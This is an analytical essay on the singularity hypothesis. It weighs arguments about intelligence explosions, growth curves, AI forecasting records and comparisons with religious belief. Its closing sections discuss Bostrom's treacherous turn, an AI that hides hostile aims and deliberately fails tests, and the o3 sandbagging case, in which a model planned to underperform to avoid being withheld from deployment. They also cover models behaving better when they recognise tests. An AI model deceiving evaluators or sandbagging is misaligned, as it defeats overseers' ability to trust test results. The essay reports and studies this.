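Chalmers's third premise is where the explosion comes in, and it relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations the machines are a thousand times as intelligent as the first, if such a number means anything. Now suppose that the gain shrinks by a tenth each time, so that it is 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%. The total is then

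1.1 × 1.09 × 1.081 × …

which never reaches 2.7, even after endlessly many generations. A decline that nobody would notice from one machine to the next is enough to turn an explosion into a modest improvement.

Chalmers separates this argument from the idea of a speed explosion, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If computing speed doubles after every two years of a designer's work, and the designers are computers that run at the new speed, then each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he thinks the process could still go far past human level before it reached a physical limit.

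### Who has to prove what?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth assumptions. He thinks Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, in which a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Relying on this example is a serious weakness because an intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold through many generations.

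He also gives general reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can hold up a whole process. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions. Large increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

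Thorstad places the burden of proof on defenders of the Singularity because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a claim with a low prior probability needs strong evidence to become credible. Defenders can't meet this burden by showing that explosive growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out. Until they meet it, he thinks we should give their claim little credence.

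The rule is right, but it doesn't settle how low the prior should be. Thorstad gets his low figure by comparing an intelligence explosion with other periods of rapid growth, most of which ended early. A defender could compare it with the whole of economic history, in which growth has sped up over thousands of years, and start with a higher prior. The prior also depends on how much growth the claim requires. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, but if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Twenty years would be soon enough for Chalmers, whose argument only requires an explosion within decades, so refuting the idea that intelligence grows towards infinity in a year and a half would not refute his argument.

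That year and a half comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad also examines. Bostrom divides the effort going into improving a machine by the machine's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that people supply constant effort, that the machine adds effort in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and that the two are equal at the start, when *I* is 1. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, then

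d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*)

Bostrom sets the constant *k* so that human effort alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. With the machine's help, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom bases the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, which he treats as steady progress from roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising. For hardware, at least, this doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over that period. Eighteen times the effort therefore added about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per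 extra transistor fell by a factor of roughly 160,000, and recalcitrance rose only if it is measured as effort per doubling.

The dispute depends on how intelligence relates to hardware, as Thorstad partly recognises. He points out that transistor counts grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises by one unit each time hardware doubles, Thorstad is right and progress needs more and more effort, but if intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, Bostrom is nearly right.

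Chess doesn't settle this, because progress in chess can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. Thorstad takes chess as evidence for slow growth because Elo ratings have risen steadily while computing power grew exponentially. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown which scale measures the ability to design better machines, so Chalmers's 10% gains and Thorstad's linear ones are both hard to interpret.

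### The weaker version

*Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, is the most direct published reply. They posted the paper on an online forum for comment. In it, they distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version faces much less serious objections and is nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would explode.

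*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of an academic talk, makes a more modest claim. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but describes as credible the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad complains about this kind of move in an Into AI Safety interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he discusses why people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. People should give up claims they can't support, but retreating becomes a fault if they defend the weak version in debate while still using the strong one to decide what matters. The weak version also needs its own figures, because "rapid" progress in a "short" time could mean nearly anything. People could check a more specific claim, such as that some measured ability will double within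 a year.

Readers on the forum questioned the assumption in Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model that doubling computing power would double AI research effort. One objected that identical copies of an AI share the same blind spots, and that five copies of a chatbot wouldn't produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. He argued that a laboratory that keeps hiring must eventually take worse researchers, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn something new. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Another reader checked the paper's estimates of how research effort translates into progress, and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two numerical errors.

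Researchers can at least study the question about copies by experiment, giving a research problem to one copy of a system, then ten, then a thousand, and comparing the results. Thorstad's general reasons for doubt and Chalmers's example of Turing don't suggest tests nearly as clear.

### Exponentials and S-curves

According to the Argument from Acceleration, technology will keep speeding up as it has in the past. The argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Eden and colleagues describe it as an induction from past trends, mainly in computing and economic growth.

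Such inductions can go badly wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to the growth of the world's population:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a formula to estimates of past world population. The formula matched those estimates well, but it makes the population infinite on the date in the title. It gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion. The population growth rate peaked within about a decade of the paper's publication.

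In the volume that Eden and colleagues edited, Theodore Modis argues that all natural growth behaves like this sooner or later. His standard case is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential. At a share *p* of the ceiling, the initial exponential exceeds the curve by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) of the curve's value. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is about 15%, which Modis thinks most people would notice. From then on, the quantity can grow only another seven- or eightfold. He finds that growth in oil production, computer chips and world population began to look dramatic at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for further growth by a factor of 14 at most.

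His calculation works only once the gap has appeared. A curve at 1% of its ceiling is about 1% below the exponential, and a curve at a millionth of its ceiling is a millionth below it. Ordinary scatter in the data would hide both gaps, so while growth still looks exponential, nobody can tell from the data how high the ceiling is. Everything surely levels off in the end, but that doesn't show that machines will level off below human intelligence.

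Modis also made predictions that we can now check. From the trend up to about 2012, he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before it stopped growing. Intel's Poulson processor, his latest data point, had 3.1 billion. Ten years later, one of Nvidia's chips had 80 billion. He thought that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would level off for the time being at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024, more than 90% of Americans and about two thirds of the world's population were online. Oil production in the United States, his model of a natural S-curve, should have kept falling after its midpoint, but new drilling methods raised it above the 1970 peak in 2018.

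Modis had a stronger case against the simplest exponential view. He listed 28 turning points from the Big Bang to the internet and fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the gaps between them. The exponential predicted turning points of similar size in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then more in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. Hardly anyone would say that 2025 had more turning points than the twentieth century, so this exponential has failed. Whether the S-curve has also failed depends on whether the AI systems of the early 2020s count as a turning point, and there is no rule for deciding what counts. Modis also admits that events may seem to crowd towards the present only because people remember recent ones better.

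In a reply printed after the chapter, Ray Kurzweil says he made the same point about S-curves in his own book. Any one technology levels off, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He says the amount of calculation a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially, as it had for more than a century. He puts the final physical limit on computation trillions of times above what present machines can do. To show that software improves too, he cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

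Kurzweil is right that Modis mostly tested him on things he hadn't claimed, such as car accidents and deaths from AIDS, and the history of US oil since 2012 fits Kurzweil's picture of one method replacing another. But he infers from about five changes of technology that another will always come in time, without a law to support that inference. Modis adds that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Kurzweil's limit from physics shows only that more growth is possible, just as Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a satellite was possible.

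In a short comment on the chapter, Vernor Vinge asks the most important questions for the Singularity, which are how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will reach that level. Progress could reach it on an S-curve with a high enough ceiling, or fall short on an exponential that someone stops too early, but neither man's curves include the required level.

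### Ninety-five predictions

Forecasters' records are another way to judge how well people can predict when a technology will be invented. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of forecasts about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those dates to a single year and compared it with the year the forecaster made the prediction.

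More than a third of the forecasters placed human-level AI between fifteen and twenty-five years ahead. This pattern held in different decades, as one would expect if people choose a distance that feels exciting but safe. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict the Singularity for just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. For the forecasters whose ages they could find, they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The predictions didn't cluster around the expected time of death. Some forecasters hoped to see human-level AI and others didn't, so this kind of wishful thinking doesn't explain the dates.

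Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, reported that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People who still cite the study as proof that experts know nothing about the subject are relying on that error. Another weakness is that the study's collection contains only predictions people chose to publish, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a thousand years away has little reason to write about it.

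Surveys of AI researchers can produce very different dates depending on how the question is worded. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so a difference of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

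Forecasters have found it hard to predict AI progress even a few years ahead. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score that AI would get on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following summer. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, to predict results on several such tests. When it checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. In July 2025 two laboratories announced that their AI had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal there by 2025 at 2.3%, and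 the experts at 8.6%.

How accurate Kurzweil's predictions appear depends a good deal on who judges them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated his predictions for 2009 lower, and judged more than half of those for 2019 plainly false.

These errors run in both directions. Good, Vinge and others expected human-level or superhuman machines too early. Chalmers also cites a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 expected progress on tests to come later than it did. No single correction, such as adding twenty years to every forecast, fits both groups. The recent surprises should make people less confident that human-level AI is far away, but they don't establish when it will arrive,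 because the Singularity has no agreed way of being scored as a mathematics test does.

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. He thought extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide to when it would arrive, because the main obstacle was software.

### If and then

In 2007, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann published a criticism that applies to all these arguments. In writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, he kept finding sentences that begin with something that might happen, such as "if brain implants ever let people read each other's thoughts", and continue with something we must do now, such as "then we need new laws on privacy". By the end of the sentence, the writer treats the implants as certain. Nordmann called this the "if and then". He thought ethical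 concern was scarce and that this way of arguing diverted it from real problems to imaginary ones.

Thought-reading implants might have a 10% chance of existing and, if they exist, a 90% chance of causing a crisis. The chance of a crisis from implants would then be 9%, but a reader who forgets the "if" would put it at 90%. People make the same mistake with Drexler's assemblers when they turn "physics allows this" into "this is coming". They also make it with Chalmers's argument when they repeat its conclusion without the qualifier "absent defeaters", which Chalmers included in every line.

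Rebecca Roache, a British philosopher, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that nobody can know which possible futures deserve attention without first thinking about some that turn out not to. She added that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave people unprepared if one came true. She also argued that probability shouldn't be the only guide to ethical concern, since an unlikely disaster can deserve more concern than a likely nuisance.

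Roache answers Nordmann's proposal about where to direct concern, but Nordmann's point about reasoning still holds. People can study an if-then claim for years without believing the "if" part. Airlines, for example, train pilots for engine failures that most of them will never experience, and this training doesn't imply that the engines are about to fail.

The disagreement affects charitable giving. Thorstad says that belief in the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing an AI catastrophe. He argues in Into AI Safety for working on poverty and disease instead. Roache's reply allows for both, but the right split depends on how likely the speculative outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Two donors who agree with her could still give to different causes if one puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10% and the other at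 0.01%.

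## Is belief in the Singularity a religious belief?

Nordmann complained that writers on technology forget that their own claims are conditional. Harsher critics say that people who expect the Singularity are relying on faith, and a popular joke calls it "the rapture of the nerds". Comparisons with religion tend to mix three charges: that the belief resembles religion in content, that religious motives or traditions produced it, and that people hold it without adequate evidence. Only the third bears directly on whether the claim is scientific, since a belief could match a religious story in every detail and still have good evidence behind it.

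### Life after death as software

In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, a chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares traditional religious teaching with the writings of Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. She calls their outlook "techno-supernaturalism". On this view, a person is a pattern of information that runs on a brain and could run on a computer after the brain dies. Moravec and Tipler expect future machines to bring back everyone who has ever lived. Proudfoot finds a close match in the teaching of Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi who held that the world to come consists of souls without bodies and that nobody on earth can comprehend their bliss. Bostrom, writing as an imaginary posthuman, similarly describes a joy "that you cannot fathom". Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through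 the universe until the universe becomes conscious, and says that this is about as close to God as he can imagine.

In a summary written with Robinson, the religion scholar Robert Geraci traces the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation. In those texts, the world is sharply divided into good and evil, God will soon replace it with a new one, and the faithful will receive purified bodies to live there. In what Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI, evolution replaces God in bringing about the new world, and the purified bodies are machines or software. An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes two current versions of the story, in which an intelligence explosion brings either an age of abundance or a catastrophe, whereas apocalyptic texts usually include both, for different people.

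Much of this is not part of the Singularity claim. Machines could surpass people and improve themselves without anyone living for ever. Proudfoot treats these claims separately, and points out that even if Kurzweil is right about the technology, he still needs a theory of what would make a future program the same person as someone who has died. She also asks why superhuman machines would want to resurrect us. Tipler thinks they would feel obliged to honour their "ultimate parents", but Proudfoot replies that they may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

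Proudfoot is most critical of how Kurzweil treats an objection to his own theory. Kurzweil holds that he is his pattern, yet he concedes that if someone copied the pattern into a computer while he was alive, the copy would not be him. He then writes, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems to our understanding to be false. That is fair to this passage, but keeping a theory despite a known problem isn't always an act of faith. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity for more than fifty years after Le Verrier found that it didn't account for Mercury's orbit. They had good reason to, because the theory had predicted so much else correctly, whereas Kurzweil's theory of personal identity has no such record.

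### What a religious origin would prove

In a response that follows Proudfoot's chapter, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen considers it obvious that religious belief in an afterlife directly inspired the technological version. He suggests that even a convinced atheist may be tempted to reinterpret the afterlife scientifically, so that it no longer converts people to religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler finds a similar pattern in openly atheist communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious stories and images.

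Proudfoot suggests that fear of death motivates belief in the Singularity. According to terror management theory in psychology, people control their terror of knowing they will die by believing in some kind of immortality. This may explain the appeal of uploading, but it doesn't explain the dates people give for human-level AI, since Armstrong and Sotala found that those dates don't cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths.

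Even if the whole idea of the Singularity came from religion, it could still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical Creation. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation from every direction in the sky, which Lemaître's kind of theory explained and Hoyle's own theory did not. Lemaître insisted on keeping his physics separate from his religion, but the radiation would have been just as good evidence for his theory if he had taken the idea from Genesis.

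Heylighen's own position illustrates the same point. He accepts that religion inspired the hope of technological immortality, and he rejects the idea that a machine could resurrect someone decades after death, because the copy would lack the person's body and surroundings. Yet he thinks a person could in principle survive by replacing body parts with electronics one at a time. He dismisses Proudfoot's puzzles about copies as "analytic nitpicking" because he thinks personal identity is too fluid for strict logic. Whether he is right about that depends on what identity is, not on the history of the idea.

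A religious motive can still affect how much other people's belief counts as evidence. If people who fear death would expect the Singularity whether or not it was coming, their expectation is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Learning about the motive then removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't give a reason to disbelieve it. The same applies to sceptics who reject machine intelligence because they want human beings to be special.

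Resemblance to religion can also lower a claim's prior probability. For thousands of years, people have predicted that the world was about to be transformed. For example, followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. If a thousand such predictions have failed and none has come true, a standard rule of thumb gives the next one a chance of about one in a thousand. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Messiah* grants that the base rate is low but accepts the arguments about AI risk anyway. The commenter writes that people who have often heard convincing arguments for conclusions that turned out to be wrong stop treating a convincing argument as much evidence. This is often sensible, but taken too far it prevents people from trusting their own reasoning at all.

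The base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that a prediction resembles earlier ones. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, which has no causal connection with the end of the world, so his failure is weak evidence against a forecast based on computers. An apocalyptic style doesn't make a claim false either, since some environmental campaigners write that way and the planet is warming.

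### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the charge about evidence most fully in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), another chapter in the same volume. Fideism is the view that belief may rest on faith, without argument or evidence.

Bringsjord and his colleagues begin with events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if learning that it had happened, or was going to happen, would make rational people greatly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can see at present, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their main examples are the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the virgin birth and the resurrection of Jesus. The Singularity also has all three properties. They don't call it supernatural,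 but they think philosophers should judge belief in it by the same standards as belief in miracles.

For those standards they use a scale of nine grades from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The upper five are:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1 |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me. |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The accused is guilty, on evidence strong enough for a murder conviction. |
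| Probable | The accused is guilty, on evidence that favours guilt but is too weak to convict. |
| Counterbalanced | A claim that a rational person would bet neither on nor against. |

Four more grades run down from there to "certainly false".

Someone who believes in a weighty, unseen event that is distant in time can justify the belief in two ways. A rationalist needs a deductively valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Stricter rationalists require the premises to be evident or certain, and Bringsjord and his colleagues say they hold the strictest view. An empiricist needs to perceive the being or event directly, perhaps with some valid deduction added. Anyone who believes without meeting either standard is a fideist, because every argument they have includes at least one premise that is no more probable than its negation.

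The empiricist test excludes most indirect evidence by definition. On 22 September 1846, the day before Galle observed Neptune, Le Verrier's case for the planet would have failed this test, since nobody had knowingly seen it. His case might have passed the rationalist test, if Newton's law and the absence of any other cause both counted as probable. Claims about the future therefore depend almost entirely on the rationalist test. That test is also strangely lenient towards long arguments, because Bringsjord and his colleagues use the weakest-link rule.

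### Why they reject Chalmers's argument

Bringsjord and his colleagues apply the rationalist test to Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will come, that it will produce something more intelligent, and that this will produce superintelligence. They agree that the argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its premises, and they concentrate on the premise that human-level AI will come.

To show that it isn't certain, they describe a hypothetical situation in which it is false. In this situation, human minds work like infinite-time Turing machines, imaginary computers that can finish infinitely many steps and then carry on. Neither AI nor the process of building it goes beyond what ordinary computers can do. AI would then never match people, and nothing in logic or mathematics rules this out.

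One can deny the premise consistently, but the same is true of almost any claim about the world, including that the sun will rise tomorrow. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues also say that the same reasoning keeps the premise from being beyond reasonable doubt, but a doubt can be consistent without being reasonable. For example, it would hardly be reasonable for a juror to acquit because the accused might have an unknown identical twin. To make their doubt reasonable, Bringsjord and his colleagues need evidence that brains do something no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord has argued for this at length elsewhere, but few cognitive scientists agree with him.

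They next ask whether the premise is evident, which would require people to see human-level AI approaching. Writing in 2012, they saw no sign of this. They wrote that a bright toddler had a far better command of language than any machine, and that no machine could take a mathematical description of a function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for the simple functions in introductory programming courses.

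The remaining grade is "probable". Bringsjord and his colleagues argue against it by saying that AI has had very fast hardware and more than two thousand years, counting from Aristotle's logic, yet its programs still can't program as well as a mediocre beginner. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument" and offer one they consider more principled. They argue that anyone who says machines will probably become more intelligent than people ought to know what the difference would consist of, but they searched the writings of people who expect the Singularity and found no account of it. They don't think greater speed is enough, because we wouldn't be impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running a well-known method on very fast hardware.

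In "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello conclude that people who believe in the Singularity are fideists, but not that the Singularity won't happen. They say that they have friends whose religious beliefs have no rationalist or empiricist basis, and that the lack of such a basis doesn't show those beliefs to be false.

They also criticize a narrower claim than the one Chalmers defends. They define the Singularity as arriving within a century, whereas Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI alone. His three premises mention no date, so even if they were all certain, they wouldn't support believing that the Singularity will arrive within a hundred years. This supports the verdict on people who confidently expect an early Singularity, but it isn't an objection to Chalmers.

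### Vinge and Anissimov reply

In one of two short replies printed after the chapter, Vernor Vinge rejects its standard of proof. He writes that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that scientists combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. People can seldom run such experiments on future technology, so he recommends preparing several scenarios and watching for the symptoms and milestones of each. He doesn't mind if some of the people involved are a little fideistic, because entrepreneurs with no faith in their ideas would invent less.

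Vinge also answers the demand to say what superhuman intelligence would consist of. He describes one form, "weak superhumanity", as a machine that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, and is then run much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under an hour. This meets the objection about the chess-playing aliens, because the faster machine would have the whole range of human abilities. Vinge agrees that 2012 software would be an absurd candidate at any speed. He calls this form weak because he expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed, but he doesn't define the stronger form here.

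He liked the programming challenge best. "Tell me more!" he wrote, and said it sounded possible with the computers and software of the time. He was probably too optimistic about the technology of 2012, but he was right to treat the challenge as a milestone. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its Codex model solved 29% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt. In 2023 the company's GPT-4 solved 67% of the same problems, and later models have solved nearly all of them. Chatbots can now also hold conversations far beyond any toddler's ability. No machine can write a program for every function, because some functions are uncomputable, but this limit doesn't affect the problems set in introductory courses.

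The other reply is by Michael Anissimov, a writer who supported the Singularity Institute's work. He objects to the idea that human minds might be able to do things ordinary computers can't. He says that most cognitive scientists regard intelligence as a collection of rough mental procedures, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He adds that people have often wrongly believed themselves exceptional, for example when they thought of themselves as separate from the animals.

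Anissimov slightly misreads the passage he attacks. Bringsjord and his colleagues only *suppose* that minds exceed ordinary computers, to show that the premise isn't certain, and he doesn't refute that. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't help him, because it doesn't establish whether brains work by step-by-step procedures. His case is stronger against the claim that the doubt is reasonable, because the lack of evidence for such powers in the brain supports him. He doesn't discuss toddlers, programming or what superhuman intelligence would consist of.

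Neither reply shows that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI, or that more intelligent AI will lead to superintelligence. Bringsjord and his colleagues say little about those two premises, though their charge is now strongest against them. Progress since 2012 raises the first premise on their own scale, but the other two still depend on how fast machines can improve machines.

The progress also counts against the word "fideistic". In 2012 Bringsjord and his colleagues could cite evidence against human-level AI, and since then evidence for it has appeared. A claim that evidence can count for or against is not a matter of faith, even if some people accept it on faith. Kierkegaard, their model of a fideist, recommended believing the absurd, whereas someone who overrates Chalmers's argument is making an ordinary mistake and may correct it when shown better evidence. Someone who gives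 the Singularity a 10% chance is not a believer in the relevant sense.

### The road to the Celestial City

Philosophers of religion have also discussed whether a claim can be factual when nobody can test it yet. In the mid-twentieth century, logical positivists held that a claim about the world is meaningless unless observation could in principle verify it, and many dismissed talk of God on this ground. The British philosopher John Hick answered them by their own standard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*.

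Hick imagined two men walking along the same road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City, and the other that it leads nowhere. They meet the same pleasures and hardships, which the first man interprets as preparation for the City and the second as having no larger meaning. They expect the same things from the road itself, so nothing that happens on the way can settle their disagreement, but one of them will prove to have been right when they turn the last corner.

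Belief in an afterlife has the same structure, except that the dead could only discover that it is true, since they wouldn't exist to notice if it were false. Hick concluded that the belief is verifiable if true but not falsifiable if false, and that this is enough to make it a factual claim.

Like belief in an afterlife, the claim that "the Singularity will happen some day" can't be refuted if it is false, but for a different reason. The Singularity claim has no deadline, so adding a date would make it refutable. A date wouldn't make belief in an afterlife refutable, because if that belief is false, no one survives death to find out.

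Uploading is a closer match to Hick's afterlife. If Kurzweil moved his mind into a computer, he would know if he had survived, but he wouldn't be there to find out if he hadn't. Either way, the uploaded mind would remember his life and sincerely report that the transfer had worked, so outsiders couldn't tell from this report whether he had survived. Claims that AI will kill everyone have the opposite problem, because nobody will be left to confirm them if they are true.

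Some of Hick's critics argued that the Christian God's existence would be falsifiable after all, since the dead might wake up in an afterlife ruled by someone else. Others thought that observations in this life could count against it. Paura (2019) quotes the theologian John Macquarrie as writing that a universe headed for an all-enveloping death "might be held to falsify Christian faith". Macquarrie was in effect naming evidence that people could look for before they die. Forecasters of the Singularity could likewise give people something to look for in advance by saying what should happen before it.

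Hick was arguing that belief in God is meaningful, not that it is true. He thought the world was ambiguous enough that people could interpret it with or without God. A defender of the Singularity who says "wait and see" has likewise shown that the claim has factual meaning, but has not yet given anyone a reason to believe it.

### An AI that hides its aims

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at Galway, argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that religious believers and people who worry about AI can also respond in the same way when evidence seems to go against them. He takes the risks of AI seriously and says he wants to "debug" the case for them.

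He starts from the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it, yet some suffering seems to serve no purpose. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. Critics of religion infer that such suffering probably has no purpose. Sceptical theists reject this inference. They argue that we know too little about good and evil for our failure to see a purpose to be evidence that none exists.

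Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One precaution is to keep a new AI in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replies that a hostile AI might recognise the tests and behave well until people could no longer stop it, then turn against them. He calls this a "treacherous turn". The AI might also deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone. Good behaviour then stops counting as evidence of good aims, just as apparently pointless suffering stops counting as evidence against God.

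Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. If a sceptical theist finds an injured child in the woods, then for all they know the suffering may serve some greater good, so they seem to have no clear reason to help. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn has a similar consequence. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already be doing so, and he asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might be waiting to act.

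Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps such suspicion is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise because past sunrises can't guarantee another, and we should go on trusting careful tests. Or perhaps it is justified, in which case even Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should stop developing AI. Danaher thinks this scepticism is easier to defend about an AI's intentions than about God's. God is supposed to have created everything, so anything in the world might reveal God's intentions, whereas people can judge an AI only from limited behaviour in artificial surroundings.

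The comparison with sunrise is unfair to Bostrom because some machines, unlike the sun, behave differently when they are being watched. Five months after Danaher's paper appeared, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully control their pollution only during them. Engineers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road, where the software didn't detect a test.

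This suggests that the value of good behaviour depends on how often the AI can tell that it is in a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has hostile aims. A harmless model passes every test. A hostile one passes every test it recognises and half of those it doesn't. After ten passes, the chance that the model is hostile is:

- about 0.02% if it never recognises a test;
- about 13% if it recognises nine tests in ten, independently each time;
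- still 20% if it recognises every test.

Danaher's problem arises in full only in the last case. Researchers can investigate the figure for AI, but sceptical theists have no way to estimate the corresponding figure for God.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported a small case of a model deliberately underperforming. After reading that it might not be deployed if it scored too well on a chemistry test, OpenAI's model o3 planned in its written reasoning to get some answers wrong. Training against hidden misbehaviour reduced such actions in the researchers' tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they took the situation to be a test. Part of the improvement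 may therefore have come from recognising the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

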